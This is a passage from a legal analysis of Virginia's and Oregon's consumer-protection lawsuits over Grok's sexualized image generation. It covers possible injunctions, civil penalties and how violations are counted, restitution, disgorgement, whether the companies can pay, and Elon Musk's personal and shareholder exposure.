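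Devin Kim's suit may test the narrower question of whether SpaceX took on xAI's liabilities. Kim sued X.AI Corp. and SpaceX in a California state court in June. He had lost his job more than four months before SpaceX bought xAI, so his claim against SpaceX seems to depend on SpaceX having taken on those liabilities. If the judge has to decide that, both sides will need to produce whatever agreements and merger records exist, and Virginia and Oregon will be able to use them.

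## What a judgment could reach

Both states want court orders, civil penalties, their legal costs and the companies' profits, according to The Record. Virginia also wants relief for X users and for the people in the images, Willis reports. Naming X Corp. matters for most of these requests because it controls the posts on X and sells subscriptions there. Naming SpaceX matters mainly because it can move Grok from one company to another and can pay a very large judgment.

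### Court orders

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Virginia's statute lets a court issue one to stop violations even without proof that anyone lost money, and Oregon's lets a court add whatever orders it needs to end an unlawful practice.

SpaceXSI could obey an order to strengthen Grok's filters or remove "Spicy" mode, but X Corp. would have to delete posts from X or correct X's promises to its users. A court could also order X Corp. to disconnect Grok's account from X, which would stop people from making images in replies there even if SpaceXSI did nothing. People could still use Grok's own app and website, so an order against X Corp. alone would leave much of the problem in place.

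Under Oregon's procedural rules, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone who knows of the order and actively works with them to break it. Virginia's courts apply similar principles. An order against SpaceXSI would therefore bind its managers, including Musk if he is one of its officers, but would not automatically bind SpaceX or X Corp.

This leaves a gap if the business moves to another company. In *Alemite v. Staff* (1930), a federal appeals court held that an order against an employer did not bind a former employee who later did the same thing on his own. If a court ordered SpaceXSI alone to keep a filter in place, and SpaceX then transferred Grok's software and engineers to a new subsidiary, the new company would not have been a party to the case. The states could argue that it was helping SpaceXSI evade the order, or that it was bound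 by the order because it had knowingly taken over the business. The Supreme Court accepted the second kind of argument in *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973), a labor case. The states would probably win if the transfer was an obvious attempt to evade the order, but they would have to prove it in a new dispute while Grok kept running.

The group already divides its AI operations among several companies. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a subsidiary, CTC, that leases computing hardware for the AI business. It also describes a pollution suit against X.AI Corp. and another company, MZX Tech, LLC, over the turbines that power one of the data centers. The group may change again, since SpaceX told investors in October that it was evaluating a combination with Tesla.

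If an order bound SpaceX directly, SpaceX could not escape it by moving Grok between subsidiaries. The states could get some of the same protection without binding SpaceX by asking for an order that covers any later version of Grok and requires SpaceXSI to give notice before transferring it. But SpaceXSI does not control its owner, so an order against SpaceX would be safer. A court could issue one only if it had jurisdiction over SpaceX and a legal ground for holding it responsible.

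The companies might also try to limit an order by geography. Claims Journal reports that xAI said in January it had blocked images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", so the companies can apparently vary Grok's behavior by location. A filter that worked only for users in Virginia would not protect a Virginian whose photograph someone in Ohio altered. Virginia would need an order that also covered images of its residents made elsewhere, and the companies would probably object that this regulates conduct outside the state.

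### Civil penalties

The maximum penalty is ten times higher in Oregon than in Virginia.

| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation | $25,000 per violation |
| State of mind required | Willful, which the statute does not define | Willful, meaning that the company knew or should have known its conduct was a violation |
| Maximum for willfully breaking an injunction | $5,000 per violation | $25,000 per violation |
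| Source | Code of Virginia, section 59.1-206 | Oregon Revised Statutes, sections 646.605 and 646.642 |

Oregon's definition of "willful" is fairly easy to meet, since it covers a company that should have known better. One way Virginia can prove a willful violation is to show that a company continued a practice after the attorney general notified it by certified mail that the practice was illegal. That is enough evidence unless the company rebuts it. The attorney general must also normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before suing, which may be how SpaceX knew in October that Virginia was considering a case. A certified letter would help prove willfulness only for violations after it arrived, so it would not show that the January violations were willful.

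A court would assess each company's state of mind separately. It could find that SpaceXSI knew its filters were failing but that X Corp. honestly believed what SpaceXSI had told it about the filters. X Corp. would then owe no penalty in Virginia, though the court could still order it to stop.

#### Counting the violations

Neither statute defines what counts as one violation, and how violations are counted could affect the total far more than the number of defendants would. For a hypothetical 10,000 violations in each state, the maximum would be $25 million in Virginia and $250 million in Oregon.

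Now suppose that those 10,000 violations came from counting the accounts in each state whose owners saw a company's false promises about Grok. The company made five such promises, every owner saw all five, and Grok made 2,000 unlawful images of people in each state. The same facts could produce any of these totals:

| What the court counts | Violations in each state | Maximum in Virginia | Maximum in Oregon |
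|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 5 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| Images | 2,000 | $5 million | $50 million |
| Accounts | 10,000 | $25 million | $250 million |
| Each statement seen by each account | 50,000 | $125 million | $1.25 billion |

Counting images suits a claim that the product itself was unlawful. It suits a deception claim less well, because deception depends on what a company told consumers, and one false promise might precede thousands of images or none. Counting statements fits deception better, but it would let a company with a very large audience pay almost nothing. Virginia will probably prefer to count accounts, because its case is about the millions of Virginians who use X.

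Courts elsewhere have accepted large counts of violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual communications, such as brochures, and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each. The appeals court removed the penalties for sales conversations because the state had too little evidence of what the salespeople said. Virginia and Oregon could face a similar problem if they can't show how many residents saw a particular post.

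Six days before the Grok suits, Oregon announced a separate chatbot case seeking $2.035 billion from OpenAI (Oregon Department of Justice, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, 2026). That sum equals exactly 81,400 violations at $25,000 each, so the state may have calculated it by counting violations. Press accounts of Oregon's Grok suit give no equivalent total.

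The amounts in both statutes are maximums, so a judge can set a lower figure. The Constitution also bars excessive fines, which limits any method of counting violations that turns a small wrong into billions of dollars in penalties.

#### Whether more defendants mean more penalties

Adding a defendant raises the maximum only if that defendant committed its own violations. Suppose SpaceXSI publishes a false policy, X Corp. separately publishes a false assurance, and the same 10,000 Virginians read both. If the court counts one violation per account, each company has committed 10,000 violations and faces a maximum of $25 million, for a total of $50 million.

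If SpaceX is liable only because a court has pierced the veil between it and SpaceXSI, the total stays at $50 million, because SpaceX has committed no additional violation and is just another company from which Virginia can collect SpaceXSI's $25 million. If SpaceX made its own false promise to the same people, the maximum would rise to $75 million.

The penalty is harder to predict when two companies commit one violation together, for instance by writing a single post. A court could penalize each company separately, since both statutes penalize any person who willfully broke the law. Or it could impose one penalty and make the companies *jointly and severally liable*, meaning that each owes the full amount until it is paid. If X Corp. and SpaceXSI jointly owed $25 million and X Corp. could pay only $5 million, the state could collect the other $20 million from SpaceXSI.

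Joint liability is common when companies together cause one loss, but it fits penalties less well, because a penalty punishes each wrongdoer for its own conduct. In *SEC v. Pentagon Capital Management* (2013), a federal appeals court held that the securities laws did not allow joint liability for a civil penalty. Neither Virginia's nor Oregon's penalty provision mentions joint liability, so the companies could argue against it there too.

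### Restitution

Virginia's courts can order restitution, the return of money or property that a company acquired from an identifiable person through an unlawful practice, but they must identify that person within 180 days of a permanent injunction. Oregon's courts have a similar power without that deadline.

The most obvious recipients of refunds are people who paid for Grok because they believed its safeguards worked. The sums may be small. If 1,000 Virginians each paid $8 a month for three months, full refunds would total $24,000. The companies could argue for less because subscribers also received other features. People who subscribed to make abusive images would have a weak claim to a refund.

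X Corp. is important for refunds because some subscribers paid it for a package that included Grok. If the states had sued only SpaceXSI, it could have argued that those customers' money went to another company. Suing SpaceX as well adds little unless it received the payments itself or the subsidiaries cannot afford the refunds.

Many of the people in the images never paid for Grok, so restitution would not compensate them for the harm they suffered. Claims Journal reports that the states are also seeking damages, but both statutes provide damages mainly to individuals who sue for themselves. The private suits already under way are more likely to compensate the people in the images.

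### Profits

Disgorgement takes away what a company gained, even if nobody can identify the customers who paid. *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* (Nanguneri, 2026) reports that Oregon wants the defendants to give up any profits from the tool. Willis quotes Virginia's allegation that SpaceX gained "substantial revenues" from Grok's use in the state, as well as data collected from consumers.

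It is uncertain whether either state can get disgorgement. Neither statute's provision on returning money mentions it, so the states would have to rely on a court's general powers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a federal law authorizing only injunctions did not let the FTC recover money. The states are in a better position than the FTC was, because both of their statutes authorize some recovery of money. But the companies could argue that legislators who provided for restitution to consumers did not also intend to let the state take profits for itself.

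If disgorgement is available, a court needs to know which company received the money. *Liu v. SEC* (2020), another federal case, limited disgorgement to a wrongdoer's net profits and noted that courts have generally not made one defendant give up profits that went to another, except where they were partners in the wrongdoing. Suppose someone buys an X subscription to use Grok's image tools. X Corp. takes the payment and passes part of it to SpaceXSI, which later sends some of its share to SpaceX. With all three in the case, the court can order each to surrender what it kept. If SpaceXSI were the only defendant, the court might reach only the part SpaceXSI kept.

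The companies would also dispute the amount, because SpaceX's AI business is losing money. Its AI segment had an operating loss of $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and, SiliconANGLE reports, another $1.26 billion in the second. If a court deducted the entire cost of building and running the business, there would be no profit to take. The states would answer that Grok's image tools brought in extra subscription money and that a court should subtract only the extra cost of providing them. That is the better measure, because a company should not keep the proceeds of a deceptive feature merely because it spent heavily on something else.

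The states could not treat all of the segment's revenue as money from Grok, because cloud computing contracts supplied $1.6 billion of it in the second quarter. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the segment's third-quarter income also came from computing leases and the coding tool Cursor. Only the companies' internal records can show how much the image tools earned.

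If a court accepts that the companies gained data through deception, the states could ask for the data to be deleted, since an award of money cannot return it. The Federal Trade Commission obtained this kind of relief in a 2021 settlement that required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures. Press accounts do not report a similar request in the Grok suits.

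### Legal costs

Virginia can recover its attorney's fees, court costs and up to $1,000 per violation in reasonable investigation expenses. In the example with 10,000 violations, that limit would be $10 million, far more than an ordinary investigation is likely to cost. Oregon's statute also provides for attorney's fees.

Naming more defendants gives the states more companies that could pay a judgment, but it also makes the lawsuits more expensive. SpaceX will probably contest jurisdiction and its role in Grok, and if it wins those arguments, the states might not recover what they spent on them.

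### Whether the companies can pay

SpaceX publishes figures for the whole group and for its AI segment, which it now calls Super Intelligence. The segment is broader than SpaceXSI and evidently includes the social network, because its first-quarter figures included an $11 million restructuring credit that SpaceX attributes to X elsewhere in its accounts.

| | Whole group | AI segment |
|---|---|---|
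| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.69 billion | $818 million |
| Operating result, first quarter | Loss of $1.94 billion | Loss of $2.47 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $14.6 billion | $7.56 billion |
| Cash and cash equivalents, 30 September | $51.3 billion | Not reported separately |

The AI segment now brings in about half of the group's revenue (Boucher, *SpaceX Q3 2026*, 2026; EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026). But it spent more than twice its third-quarter revenue on equipment and construction. The group has more than doubled its cash since the end of 2025, and much of the new money came from its June share sale.

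A judgment against SpaceXSI can be collected only from SpaceXSI's own property. The company could have valuable software and contracts but little cash, and lenders with a claim on its equipment might have to be paid first. The AI business also has large obligations, including about $9 billion of debt that SpaceX recorded at the end of March from its equipment deals with Valor. A judgment against SpaceX would avoid most of this uncertainty, although some of the group's $51.3 billion in cash belongs to subsidiaries.

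SpaceX would probably pay a judgment of ordinary size even if it were not itself liable. The $275 million maximum in the example, for both states together, is about half of one percent of the group's cash. SpaceX would have little reason to save that amount by letting creditors seize a business that produces half its revenue. SpaceX's own liability matters much more if a court counts violations in a way that leads to a judgment of billions of dollars, because SpaceX might then consider letting a subsidiary go bankrupt.

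Virginia could also have difficulty collecting civil penalties from a company based in Texas, because Texas might not have to help. A state must normally enforce money judgments from other states, but the Supreme Court has long recognized an exception for penalties that punish an offense against the public. Defendants with property or paying customers in Virginia would therefore be more useful to the state, and X Corp. and SpaceX both have customers there. The exception should not apply to restitution, which compensates individuals.

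Having SpaceX as a defendant could also make a settlement easier. SpaceX can promise money from the group and commit all its subsidiaries to the same safeguards, while SpaceXSI cannot make promises for its parent. SpaceX could sign a settlement without being a defendant, but it has more reason to negotiate while it faces a claim. In return for settling, it would probably want the states to drop their claims against every company in the group.

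### What SpaceX has told investors

Before the states sued, SpaceX warned investors in its IPO filing that Grok features such as "Spicy" mode could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. If the states prove that SpaceX itself broke their laws after the filing, the warning would help them show that it acted willfully, because it had recognized the risk and kept the feature. The warning would not show that SpaceX was responsible for Grok.

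In June, SpaceX described two proposed class actions over Grok's images, along with Baltimore's suit, and said it intended to defend itself "vigorously". It did not estimate what those cases might cost.

SpaceX has set money aside for litigation as a whole. Under its accounting policy, it records a liability when a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. The total has fallen at each report:

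- $530 million in December 2025, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*;
- $399 million at the end of March 2026, in SpaceX's June filing;
- $354 million in its first quarterly report, in August, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026).

The report on the December figure says SpaceX set the money aside partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualized images. SpaceX's June filing gives reason to doubt that Grok accounts for much of it, because the filing also describes a patent verdict against Twitter worth $172 million with interest and a €120 million European fine against X. If SpaceX reserved the full amount for both, they would make up most of the $399 million. The total also fell while the number of Grok suits was growing. SpaceX may have reduced it by paying some claims or revising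 its estimates, but the published totals do not show which.

These sums are estimates for SpaceX's accounts, so they do not limit what a court can award. SpaceX made all of them before Virginia and Oregon sued. Its 2026 annual report should be its first regular report to cover the two suits. An estimate of possible losses from Grok in that report would be far more informative for investors than the group total.

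## Elon Musk's personal exposure

Virginia blames Elon Musk in its complaint, but neither Virginia nor Oregon appears to have sued him. He could still have to testify and obey an order against his companies, and he could bear part of any loss as SpaceX's largest shareholder.

Musk himself is very unlikely to be a defendant in either lawsuit, because every reporter would have had to miss a claim against someone so famous. Silverman lists no individuals among Oregon's defendants, and Rankin mentions only companies for Virginia.

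### What the states say Musk did

Virginia alleges that Musk led the decision to use sexual content to set Grok apart and make money. According to The Record, the state says he did this even as the rest of the industry was becoming concerned about such images. That allegation is about product strategy, while Virginia's main legal claim is that the companies misled people about safeguards. To hold Musk liable for that, the state would also have to connect him to the misleading statements.

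Musk's own assurances that Grok had stopped making the images are the most promising evidence. On 14 January he also wrote on X that he was not aware of any naked images of minors generated by Grok: "Literally zero." He added that Grok makes images only when users ask for them. The post does not deny that Grok was undressing adults or putting children in sexualized clothing.

The picture of himself in a bikini that Musk posted on 31 December is better evidence of what he knew. StateScoop reports that Baltimore's suit treats the post as part of a trend on X called "put her in a bikini". The post suggests that Musk knew about the trend while it was spreading, although he could consent to a picture of himself.

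CNN reported in January that Musk had complained to xAI staff shortly before the scandal about restrictions on Grok's image generator. CNN did not name its source, and Devin Kim's suit describes Musk as wanting the models properly tested. If internal messages confirmed CNN's account, they would link Musk to the weak safeguards much more directly than his title does.

Press accounts of Oregon's complaint don't describe any specific act by Musk. In his published remarks, Rayfield blames SpaceX and xAI. There are no reports of Musk personally answering either suit, and the companies don't discuss his role in their statement.

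### When an officer is personally liable

An officer who commits a wrong while working for a company can be liable along with the company. The plaintiff does not have to pierce the corporate veil, because the claim is about the officer's own conduct. In the earlier example, a manager is responsible for the shop's false sign if he wrote it, but not merely because he runs the shop.

The clearest test in consumer protection law comes from cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission. In *FTC v. Ross* (2014), the federal appeals court that covers Virginia upheld a judgment of about $163 million against Kristy Ross, a vice president of a company that used fake virus warnings to sell software. An individual is liable under that test if two things are true:

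1. The person took part directly in the deception or had authority to control it.
2. The person knew about the deception, was recklessly indifferent to it, or suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out.

The *AMG* decision later limited the money the FTC could obtain in such cases, but it did not change the test for individual liability.

Musk had authority over xAI, so under this test the dispute would mostly be about what he knew. Virginia would have to show, for example, that he knew X's January announcement was misleading or ignored clear signs that it was. Showing that he knew Grok could make sexual images would not be enough, since xAI openly advertised "Spicy" mode.

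A state judge would not have to adopt the FTC's test, and neither the Virginia Consumer Protection Act nor Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act has a separate rule for company officers.

| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the statute covers | A "supplier" in a consumer transaction | Any "person", including an individual, acting in the course of business or an occupation |
| Relevant decision | *Miller v. Quarles* (1991): an agent who breaches a duty of their own can be liable alongside the principal | *Cortez v. Nacco* (2014): the manager of an LLC is not liable merely for holding that role but remains liable for their own wrongs |
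| Main difficulty in suing Musk | Showing that he was himself a supplier, or that the law reaches an officer who directs one | Showing that he personally committed a listed practice |

Neither decision involved consumer deception, so they support the general principle but don't settle how it applies to Musk. Oregon's statute is easier to satisfy, but Virginia seems to have made more specific allegations about him.

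### New Mexico's suit against Mark Zuckerberg

When New Mexico sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in December 2023, it also named the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as a defendant. The state alleged that Meta had failed to protect children from sexual exploitation and had misled the public about safety. In May 2024 the judge dismissed the claims against Zuckerberg but let the case against Meta continue. A jury found Meta liable in March 2026 and set penalties of $375 million.

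New Mexico won a large judgment without Zuckerberg as a defendant, and jurors still saw a recording of his testimony.

Private plaintiffs had similar trouble in federal court in California, where they argued that Zuckerberg was personally responsible for concealing the risks of Meta's products to children and emphasized how closely he controlled the company. In November 2024 the judge dismissed those claims because control was not enough without specific participation in the concealment. That reasoning would be a problem for Virginia if its evidence against Musk is mainly his authority and his enthusiasm for the product.

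Other executives have had less success getting claims against them dismissed early. Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death went forward against Character.AI's two founders as well as the company. In 2019 a Massachusetts judge refused to dismiss the state's consumer protection claims against directors and executives of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin. The state had internal documents describing how they promoted the drug. Virginia and Oregon relied heavily on news reports for their complaints, according to Rankin, so they may not yet have comparable evidence about Musk.

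### Why the states may have left Musk out

Neither attorney general is reported to have explained the decision, so the reasons here are inferences.

Jurisdiction is probably the strongest obstacle to suing Musk personally. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the Supreme Court said that a court must assess an employee's connections with a state separately from the employer's. It allowed a California actress to sue a Florida reporter and editor in California because they had aimed their article at her there. Musk lives in Texas, and his posts about Grok went to people everywhere. X Corp. has millions of accounts in Virginia, but the state could not simply treat those accounts as Musk's own dealings with Virginians.

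The states may also have decided that suing Musk personally would gain them little. SpaceX has more than enough cash to pay an ordinary judgment, and only the companies can change Grok's filters or remove posts from X. Adding Musk would bring in another set of lawyers and another motion to dismiss. It might also help the companies present the suits as a political attack by two Democratic attorneys general.

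Leaving Musk out has drawbacks, though. He controls all the companies, and a personal penalty might influence his decisions more than a corporate one would. A judgment against him would also still apply to him if he moved the AI business outside SpaceX.

#### Adding him later

Both states could ask to add Musk later. Virginia's court rules let a judge add a defendant at any stage if justice requires it, and Oregon's rules encourage judges to allow amendments. The short filing deadlines in the two consumer statutes apply to suits by individuals, so they should not stop the states from adding him. The states might first have to give Musk the notice that both statutes normally require before a suit.

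Virginia and Oregon could still hurt their chances of adding Musk as a defendant by waiting too long. The District of Columbia sued Facebook in 2018 and tried in 2021 to add Zuckerberg after reviewing company documents. The judge refused because the request came too late, so the District sued Zuckerberg separately in 2022. Virginia and Oregon would be in a better position if they asked to add Musk soon after obtaining evidence of his role.

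### Court orders and testimony

#### If the companies disobey an order

An injunction against a company also binds its officers, so a court could punish Musk for disobeying one even if he were not a defendant. In *Wilson v. United States* (1911), the Supreme Court said that officers who stop a company from complying, or fail to do what they can to make it comply, can be held in contempt.

To make a person comply with an order, an Oregon court can require them to pay up to $500 or 1% of their annual gross income, whichever is greater, for each day they remain in contempt. Someone who earned $100 million in a year could therefore face up to $1 million a day. The court can also confine them for up to six months or until they comply, whichever is shorter. Before imposing either sanction on Musk, a court would have to find that he knew about the order and could have secured compliance.

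#### Questioning Musk under oath

The states can ask to depose Musk, which means questioning him under oath before trial. His answers could help them decide whether to sue him personally. They would want to know who approved "Spicy" mode, who knew the filters were failing, and whether he was acting for xAI or SpaceX when he made decisions about Grok. Which company he was acting for could also be important to the case against SpaceX.

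The companies would probably object to a deposition of Musk. Many American courts limit the questioning of top executives, often under what is called the *apex doctrine*, because opponents can use it to harass a company or pressure it to settle. The Texas Supreme Court's version, from *Crown Central Petroleum v. Garcia* (1995), generally requires the other side to show that the executive has unique or superior knowledge, or to try less intrusive sources first. Texas law would matter if the states needed a Texas court's help to question Musk. If he is an officer of a defendant, they can seek his deposition through that company, and the judge in Virginia or Oregon would decide whether to limit it.

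Musk would have difficulty showing that he has no useful testimony to give. Virginia says he led the central decision, and both suits rely on his public assurances. A similar issue arose in a California suit against Tesla over the death of Walter Huang, who was driving with the company's Autopilot system on. Tesla argued that Musk could not remember the details of statements he had made about Autopilot and that some recordings of him might be deepfakes. In 2023 the judge tentatively ordered him to answer questions about the statements for up to three hours. The case settled in 2024.

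The states will probably get some testimony from Musk if the suits last long enough, though perhaps only a few hours on limited subjects. He may not have to testify in person, since state courts generally cannot force an out-of-state witness to attend a civil trial. The jury might instead watch recorded testimony, as New Mexico's jury did with Zuckerberg.

### Musk's shares

SpaceX's Class A common shares carry one vote each and its Class B common shares carry ten. According to the company's prospectus, Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B before the June share sale, which gave him about 85% of the votes. Those figures imply that he held about half of all shares, although some were awards he would keep only if SpaceX met performance targets. Shares issued since then will have reduced his percentages somewhat.

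Musk would therefore bear a large part of any loss to SpaceX, but the amount could be small compared with his wealth. If the group paid $275 million, the maximum in the earlier example of 10,000 violations in each state, an owner of half the company would indirectly bear about $138 million. That half was worth about $625 billion at February's valuation of $1.25 trillion, so a 1% fall in its value would cost the owner $6.25 billion.

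The suits' effect on SpaceX's share price could therefore matter far more to Musk than the penalties. The price might fall if investors expected strict limits on Grok or many similar suits from other states. That effect would be hard to separate from everything else that moves the shares.

Musk has enough voting power that other shareholders cannot outvote him over Grok, so their main remedies are to sell their shares or go to court.

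### Shareholder claims

Shareholders could bring two kinds of claims against Musk. In a *derivative suit*, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. In a securities claim, investors seek compensation for themselves, alleging that the company misled them when they bought shares.

| Claim | Possible accusation | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative suit over the purchase of xAI | Musk stood on both sides and had SpaceX buy a business with serious legal problems | Investors who bought shares in June did not own them in February |
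| Derivative suit over Grok since February | Musk knowingly had SpaceX or its subsidiaries break consumer law | Proving a knowing violation |
| Securities claim over the June prospectus | The prospectus, which Musk signed, misstated or left out an important fact about Grok | SpaceX disclosed "Spicy" mode as a risk and described several suits |

A shareholder who brings a derivative suit over the purchase must normally have owned shares when the alleged wrong took place, which leaves only people who invested while SpaceX was private. They could argue that the merger agreement gave SpaceX no protection from the lawsuits against xAI, but they also received a growing AI business in the deal.

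Texas made derivative suits harder in 2025. Its law presumes that the directors and officers of a listed company acted in good faith and in the company's interests. A shareholder must overcome that presumption and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Virginia's allegations come close to describing a knowing violation, but a shareholder would need more than Virginia's complaint to prove one.

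Texas also lets a listed company require shareholders to own a minimum stake of as much as 3% of its shares, alone or as a group, before they can bring a derivative suit. SpaceX's prospectus describes such a requirement. At February's valuation, 3% of SpaceX was worth $37.5 billion, so very few investors other than Musk could bring a case. SpaceX's governing documents also direct shareholder disputes to arbitration rather than class actions. Arbitration is private and may be too expensive for individual investors with small losses.

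Federal securities law protects Musk less in one respect. Investors suing over a false statement in a prospectus do not have to prove that he intended to deceive them, although he can defend himself by showing that he investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe it. The disclosures about Grok make such a claim difficult. People who bought shares after SpaceX's October disclosure about Virginia, which Stanciuc reports, had a further warning.

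Even if Musk became a defendant, he might not pay all the costs himself. Texas and Nevada let companies cover an officer's legal costs and some judgments if the officer acted in good faith, and companies commonly buy insurance for this. A finding that he knowingly deceived consumers would make it much harder to pass the costs to his companies or their insurers.
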